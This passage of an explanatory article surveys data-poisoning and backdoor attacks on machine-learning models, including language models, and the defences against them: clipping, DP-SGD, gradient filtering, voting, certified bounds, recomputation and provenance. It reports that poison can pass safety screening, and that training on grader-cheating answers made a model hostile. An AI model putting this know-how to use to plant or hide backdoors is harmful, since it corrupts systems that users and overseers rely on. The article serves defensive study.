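| Answers that cheat a grading rule, Qwen3-8B | Gives harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
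| Handwritten digits with a white patch | Reads a patched 5, 6, 8 or 9 as a 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the last row, the poisoned images showed the digits 0 to 4, and on those digits the patch almost always worked, with or without clean data. The clean images made the patch also work on digits the attacker had never poisoned.

The German answers appeared only when the clean data resembled the poisoned data. They disappeared when the researchers replaced the clean number lists with general instructions. They also disappeared when the names were removed from all the examples, since no feature then set the poisoned examples apart. The effect also required enough poisoned lists, about 500 for one of the models. It weakened again at very high dilution, once the average mini-batch contained less than one poisoned example.

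To explain this, Clarke and colleagues propose a regression model with one weight for the task and one for the trigger. The two always occur together in the poisoned data, so training can link the use of German to either. A penalty on large weights favours the task because it is the more prominent feature. Clean examples of the same task without German rule out the link to the task, leaving only the link to the trigger.

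The same thing can happen in the spam filter. Suppose the ordinary words in spam all share one weight. Each poisoned email raises this weight and the rare word's weight by the same amount, so without clean emails the rare word accounts for only half of the rise in the score. Clean spam pushes the shared weight back down. Further poisoned emails then raise the rare word's weight until it accounts for the whole rise.

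In the regression model, the fraction of the teacher's habit that appears in response to the trigger is

1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + qn_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The constants a and c measure how strongly the penalty resists linking the habit to the task and to the trigger, and q measures how similar the two kinds of data are. With a = 50, c = 1,500, q = 1 and 5,000 poisoned examples, adding 100,000 clean ones raises the fraction from 3% to 76%. This is close to the measured rise from 0% to 72%, but Clarke and colleagues chose the constants for illustration, so the match is not evidence for the model. The formula also fails to explain why a very large amount of poison can work without clean data, as it did for Gemma-3-4b.

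Adding clean data does not always strengthen the effect of poisoned data. Clarke and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing a quarter of a teacher model's data with data from a neutral teacher almost stopped the first teacher's behaviors from passing to the student. Their own experiments used small models and specially constructed data, and they have not tested pretraining.

The optimiser also made a large difference. All the language-model results above come from training with a version of Adam. With plain SGD, the number lists never made Gemma-3-4b answer in German, and the bird names gave Qwen3-8B its 19th-century style whether or not a prompt contained the trigger. The regression model leaves out the optimiser, so it can't account for this difference.

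## What each defence assumes about the corruption

Every defence assumes something about the corruption, for example that the errors are independent or that few examples are bad. An attacker who knows the defence can try to produce corruption that violates this assumption.

### Averaging and clipping

Using larger mini-batches as a defence assumes that errors are independent across examples. Suppose each example's gradient has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and 1% of the examples are poisoned, each adding an error of 10 in the same direction. In a mini-batch of 100, the noise and the poisoned examples each contribute an error of about 0.1 to the average gradient. Increasing the mini-batch to 10,000 reduces the noise to 0.01 but leaves the error from the poisoned examples at 0.1.

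Extra clean data dilutes a fixed number of poisoned examples, which helps against attacks on overall accuracy. It hardly helped against the backdoors Souly and colleagues studied, and in experiments by Clarke and colleagues, backdoors that had failed without the extra data worked once it was added.

Clipping and normalised steps limit the size of an update but not its direction. Training programs usually clip the average gradient of a whole mini-batch, so a single long gradient can still determine which way w moves. If 99 gradients are +1 and one is −1,000, the average is −9.01, and clipping it to length 1 gives −1. Clipping each gradient to length 1 before averaging instead gives +0.98.

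### Clipping each example and adding noise

DP-SGD, which Martín Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016, clips the gradient of each example separately and then adds random noise. For a mini-batch of m examples and a threshold λ, the update is

w ← w − (η/m)(Σ clip(g_i, λ) + zλ × Gaussian noise),

where the noise multiplier z sets the amount of noise. The purpose was differential privacy, which means that nobody should be able to tell from the trained model whether a particular person's record was in the data. A method that hides the influence of any one example should also limit the harm that one poisoned example can do.

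Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) tested this idea on small models in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*. They had noticed that poisoned examples tend to have larger gradients than clean ones, pointing in different directions. In their targeted attacks, the attacker added poison during retraining to make the model misclassify one particular test example. The last column gives the accuracy lost on ordinary inputs, relative to a model trained normally.

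| Attack | Defence | Attack success | Relative loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One poison, shopping records | None | 47% | None |
| One poison, shopping records | Clipping | 9% | Under 10% |
| One poison, CIFAR-10 | None | 50% | None |
| One poison, CIFAR-10 | Clipping and noise | 21% | 15% |
| Several poisons, shopping records | None | 100% | None |
| Several poisons, shopping records | Clipping | Over 94% | About 1% |
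| Several poisons, shopping records | Clipping and noise | 7% | 75% |

Clipping worked well against a single poisoned example. When the attacker could add more, clipping only raised the average number needed for a successful attack from about one to about five. Adding enough noise stopped most of these attacks but ruined the model.

The results were also mixed for attacks on overall accuracy. When Hong and colleagues added randomly mislabelled examples equal to 40% of the clean data, clipping reduced the relative loss of accuracy from 2.8% to 1.1%, and noise did not help further. Neither helped against a stronger attack that used thousands of copies of a few unnatural images.

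Many of the settings that worked gave no meaningful privacy guarantee, so privacy may not be what protects the model. Matthew Jagielski and Alina Oprea later made this argument, according to *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (Razmi, Lou and Xiong, 2023). Razmi and colleagues studied a backdoor in which a small patch made the model mistake one class for another. On CIFAR-10, the undefended model had an accuracy of 91%, and the trigger worked 98% of the time. Adding more noise with DP-SGD lowered both figures, and the loss of accuracy depended on the optimiser.

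Razmi and colleagues also tested PATE, another privacy method, in which models trained on separate parts of the data vote on the labels for a final model. It also resisted the backdoor, which they attribute largely to the separate training. When there were few backdoor examples, a third method, which adds noise only to the labels, removed the attack's effect and kept the highest accuracy of the methods they compared.

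### The privacy guarantee for groups

The definition of differential privacy does give a guarantee against poisoning. Let A be any outcome of training, such as a model that obeys a certain trigger. A training method has privacy level ε if, for any two data sets that differ in one example,

P(A with the first data set) ≤ e^ε × P(A with the second).

Now suppose that an attacker changes k examples. Undo the changes one at a time. Each reversal changes one example, so it contributes at most one factor of e^ε, and after k reversals

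P(A with k poisoned examples) ≤ **e^(kε)** × P(A with clean data).

At ε = 0.1, which is a strict level, ten poisoned examples can make a bad outcome at most 2.7 times as likely. For 250 poisoned examples, the factor is e^25, or about 72 billion. Even if clean training had only a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the backdoor, the upper bound on the probability would be 72, which rules nothing out because no probability exceeds 1. The guarantee therefore gives no useful bound for the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues. Keeping the factor at 2.7 for that many documents would take an ε of 0.004, which requires more noise.

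Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, proved a version of this bound for an attacker who wants to reduce some quantity, such as the distance between the trained model and a target model. To reduce its expected value tenfold at ε = 0.1, the attacker must change at least 24 examples. The attacks they tried achieved smaller reductions than the bound permits, so an attack may still fail when the bound doesn't rule it out.

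DP-SGD satisfies only a weaker definition, which adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side of the first inequality. Undoing k changes then adds

δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

to the bound. With δ = 0.00001 and ε = 0.1, this is 0.014 for 50 poisoned examples but several million for 250.

The group bound can also certify individual predictions. Suppose an operator trains many models with independent noise and uses their most common answer. If 99% of the models classify an image correctly, then at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, up to 39 poisoned examples can raise the share of wrong answers from 1% to at most 49%, so the most common answer stays the same.

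*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) derives tighter certificates by using every (ε, δ) pair that a method satisfies instead of just one, and by treating added and removed examples separately. The certificates can also allow for small changes to the test input, so they cover backdoors whose trigger barely alters an image. The experiments used only MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the operator must train many models to estimate how often each answer occurs.

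### Filtering examples by their gradients

SEVER, which Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues published in 2019, looks for poisoned examples by their effect on the spread of the gradients. It repeats three steps:

1. Train on the current data until the average gradient is close to zero.
2. Find a direction in which the gradients of individual examples vary unusually much, and remove examples far out in that direction.
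3. Train again on what remains, and stop when the filter finds no more outliers.

This works because a few examples need long gradients to have much influence. Let σ² now be the largest variance of the clean gradients in any single direction. If a share α of the examples is poisoned and their gradients are off by ℓ in one direction, the average gradient shifts by αℓ and the variance in that direction rises by about αℓ². Poison can avoid detection only if αℓ² is not much larger than σ², which limits the shift to about

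αℓ = σ√α.

If 1% of the gradients are poisoned, they can be off by about 10σ and shift the average by about 0.1σ. For a convex loss with w confined to a set of diameter D, the resulting excess loss is of order Dσ√α.

Gao, Lowy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that no algorithm can improve on this order. Their own method reaches an excess loss of about

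Dσ(√α + √(d/n))

for d parameters and n examples, leaving out logarithmic factors. The second term is ordinary sampling error, and it is no larger than the first once n is about d/α. SEVER has the same corruption term but needs far more data, on the order of

dL²/(ασ²) + dL⁴/σ⁴.

In this formula, L is the greatest distance between one example's gradient and the true gradient. With 1,000 parameters, 1% poison and L = 10σ, the new method needs about 100,000 examples and SEVER about 20 million, ignoring constants. SEVER's guarantee also requires the loss on every example to be smooth, whereas Gao and colleagues need this only for the average loss.

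The new method does this by filtering again at every step of gradient descent. SEVER's proof needs one set of good examples that behaves well at every possible w. The new method rounds w to the nearest point on a fine grid and estimates the gradient there, so its proof has to cover only finitely many points, and the set of good examples can differ from one point to the next.

Both guarantees are for convex losses. Even the smaller data requirement, d/α, is high for large models. With a billion parameters and 1% of the data poisoned, it is 100 billion examples.

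Filtering is poorly suited to rare backdoors. In the largest model Souly and colleagues trained, 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens. If each token counts as an example, their gradients could be off by almost 800σ in one direction before they doubled the variance. SEVER may also find little to remove because it inspects gradients only after training has nearly converged. When Hong and colleagues retrained a small network on images with a backdoor patch, the poisoned gradients stood out at first, but most of the difference disappeared as the network learned the patch.

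### Voting between separately trained models

If the number of poisoned examples is small, an operator can limit their influence without finding them. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate parts, trains one classifier on each, and returns the class with the most votes. A fixed function of each example determines its part, so adding an example does not move the others. Training on each part must also be repeatable, with a fixed random seed and example order.

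An attacker who adds or removes one example can then change at most one vote. If 700 of 1,000 classifiers vote "cat" and 300 vote "dog", each changed vote can narrow the gap of 400 by two, so the prediction stays the same after about 200 insertions or deletions, whatever the examples contain. Replacing an example counts as a deletion plus an insertion, so the certificate covers about 100 replacements.

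The certificate cannot exceed half the number of classifiers, but using more classifiers leaves each with less training data. The last column below gives the number of insertions or deletions that at least half of the test images provably withstand.

| Data | Classifiers | Accuracy without an attack | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
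| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |

Handwritten digits are so easy to classify that 3,000 classifiers, each trained on about 20 images, are still accurate when their votes are combined. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 classifiers are each trained on about 50 photographs, and fewer than half of their combined predictions are right.

The results are much better if the attacker can change only labels. All the classifiers can then share features learned from the unlabelled images and use the labels only for a small final step. Levine and Feizi used this method to certify half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 392 false labels, with an accuracy of 89%.

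*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that voting also protects against backdoors, because poisoned examples can corrupt only a limited number of votes even on an input that contains the trigger. The certificate assumes that the trigger would not fool a model trained on clean data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the method by giving each example to several classifiers in a controlled pattern, which allows a more precise calculation of the worst case.

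The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes such methods as assuming that few examples are poisoned relative to the size of the whole data set. The 250 documents easily meet this condition, but voting would still take a lot of compute for a language model. Certifying an answer against 250 inserted documents takes at least 500 models, even if they all agree. Splitting the 260 billion training tokens of Souly and colleagues' largest model evenly among them would give each 520 million, less than a tenth of the smallest data set in that study. The operator would also have to run all 500 models for every answer and decide when two differently worded answers count as the same vote.

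### Certified bounds for ordinary training

An operator who can calculate how far poison could have moved a single model's parameters does not need to train hundreds of models. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) calculate this by tracking, for each parameter, an interval that contains every value it could have reached under any permitted attack.

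Suppose an attacker can replace 100 of the 10,000 examples in each mini-batch, and the program clips every entry of a gradient to lie between −1 and 1. Each replacement changes an entry by at most 2, so together they change the average by at most 0.02. At a learning rate of 0.02, this can shift a parameter w by up to 0.0004 in either direction in one step. After 1,000 steps, the interval bounding w extends at least 0.4 in each direction, and usually further, because uncertainty about w also makes the gradients of the clean examples uncertain.

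If the model's prediction is the same for every combination of parameters within the intervals, no permitted attack can change it. The method changes training only by requiring clipping if the attacker can insert arbitrary examples. It typically less than doubles the running time.

The intervals are often far too wide, because the calculation lets the attacker choose the worst examples separately for each parameter, which no real attacker can do. They also widen quickly as the network gets deeper. Sosnin and colleagues therefore obtained useful bounds only for very small networks or when fine-tuning the last layers of somewhat larger ones, usually with large mini-batches and few passes through the data. In one test they fine-tuned a classifier of eye scans with 3,000 images from a rare class in each mini-batch. The certified accuracy stayed above that of the original model until about 600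 of those images could have false labels. On handwritten digits with false labels, voting gave stronger certificates in every case, although it needed 3,000 models.

Exact bounds are possible in principle for some losses. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) write the training run as one optimisation problem, with a separate copy of the parameters for every step. Solving it exactly is NP-hard in general, so they also describe looser versions that treat a few steps at a time.

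### Checking workers

Robust aggregation works only if a majority of workers are honest and have fairly similar data, and momentum helps only if the attackers can't keep changing their identities. For large models, the amount of computation the aggregation rule requires also matters. *Robust Training in High Dimensions via Block Coordinate Geometric Median Descent* (Acharya, Hashemi and colleagues, 2021) reduces this computation by applying the geometric median only to the parameters with the largest gradients and carrying the rest over to later steps. The method still tolerates corruption of just under half of the gradients, and in experiments it trained up to three times as efficiently as the full geometric median.

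Recomputation assumes that the server has a trusted machine, but not that most workers are honest. The server gives this machine the same w and the same examples as a worker, and compares the two gradients. Checking every gradient would double the computation, but random checks are enough against an attacker who has to send many false gradients. If the server checks 1% of gradients, a worker who sends 1,000 false ones, roughly the number that a run of a million steps tolerates, has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of escaping every check. The server also has to clip the gradients, because otherwise one enormous false gradient could ruin the run before any check.

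Small deliberate errors are harder to detect because different machines may round differently. The server therefore has to allow some discrepancy unless the hardware and software guarantee identical results, as in the replay tests of Zheng and colleagues. When discrepancy is allowed, a worker can pass every check with an error just below the limit, and the harm accumulates if the error always has the same direction.

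Recomputation detects incorrect calculations, including those from a defective chip, but not poisoned data. It also requires the server to know which examples the worker used. When the data must stay private, as in federated learning, a zero-knowledge proof can replace recomputation.

### Controlling what enters the data set

Data provenance is a record of where each example came from and when. If the record includes a cryptographic hash (a short code that changes whenever the file does), the operator can detect any alteration made after the data were collected. The operator can also limit how much any one source contributes. With a limit of ten documents per source, an attacker who needs 250 must control at least 25 sources, which is much harder if the sources are established publishers than if they are free accounts. If a source later proves malicious, the operator can use the record to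 remove everything that came from it, but may then have to retrain the model.

Screening removes suspicious examples before training and relies on poisoned examples looking unusual. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) got past a range of common filters by designing poisoned examples to pass them and placing those examples close together, so that each had similar neighbours. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error rate of a simple spam classifier from 3% to 24%.

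The poison may also contain nothing a reader would object to. Clarke and colleagues taught a model to answer in German by training it on lists of numbers that contained no German. Balcells Obeso and colleagues found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### The defences compared

In the table below, broad poisoning means poisoning that aims to lower overall accuracy.

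| Defence | Random faults | Byzantine workers | Broad poisoning | Backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger mini-batches | Effective if errors are independent with mean zero | Ineffective | Ineffective if the share of poison is fixed | Ineffective |
| Clipping | Limits rare, huge errors | Limits the damage per step | Weak against many poisoned examples | Weak against many poisoned examples |
| Robust aggregation with momentum | Effective if few machines are faulty | Effective if most workers are honest and have similar data | Effective under the same conditions | Small, persistent pushes may get through |
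| DP-SGD | Limits the effect of any one bad example | Ineffective if workers do the clipping themselves | Helps against weak attacks | Guarantee covers only a few examples |
| Filtering by gradients | Removes large outliers | Removes reports that stand out | Near-optimal for convex losses | May miss rare triggers |
| Separate training and voting | Each bad example affects one vote | Works if each worker trains only one of the models | Certified for up to half the vote gap | Certified for up to half the vote gap |
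| Certified training bounds | Cover bad examples, not faulty chips | Not designed for this | Useful for very small models | Useful for very small models and slight triggers |
| Recomputation | Finds false calculations | Finds all but very small lies | Ineffective | Ineffective if the data are poisoned |
| Provenance and screening | Remove some junk data | Ineffective | Make poisoning harder | Miss poison that looks normal |
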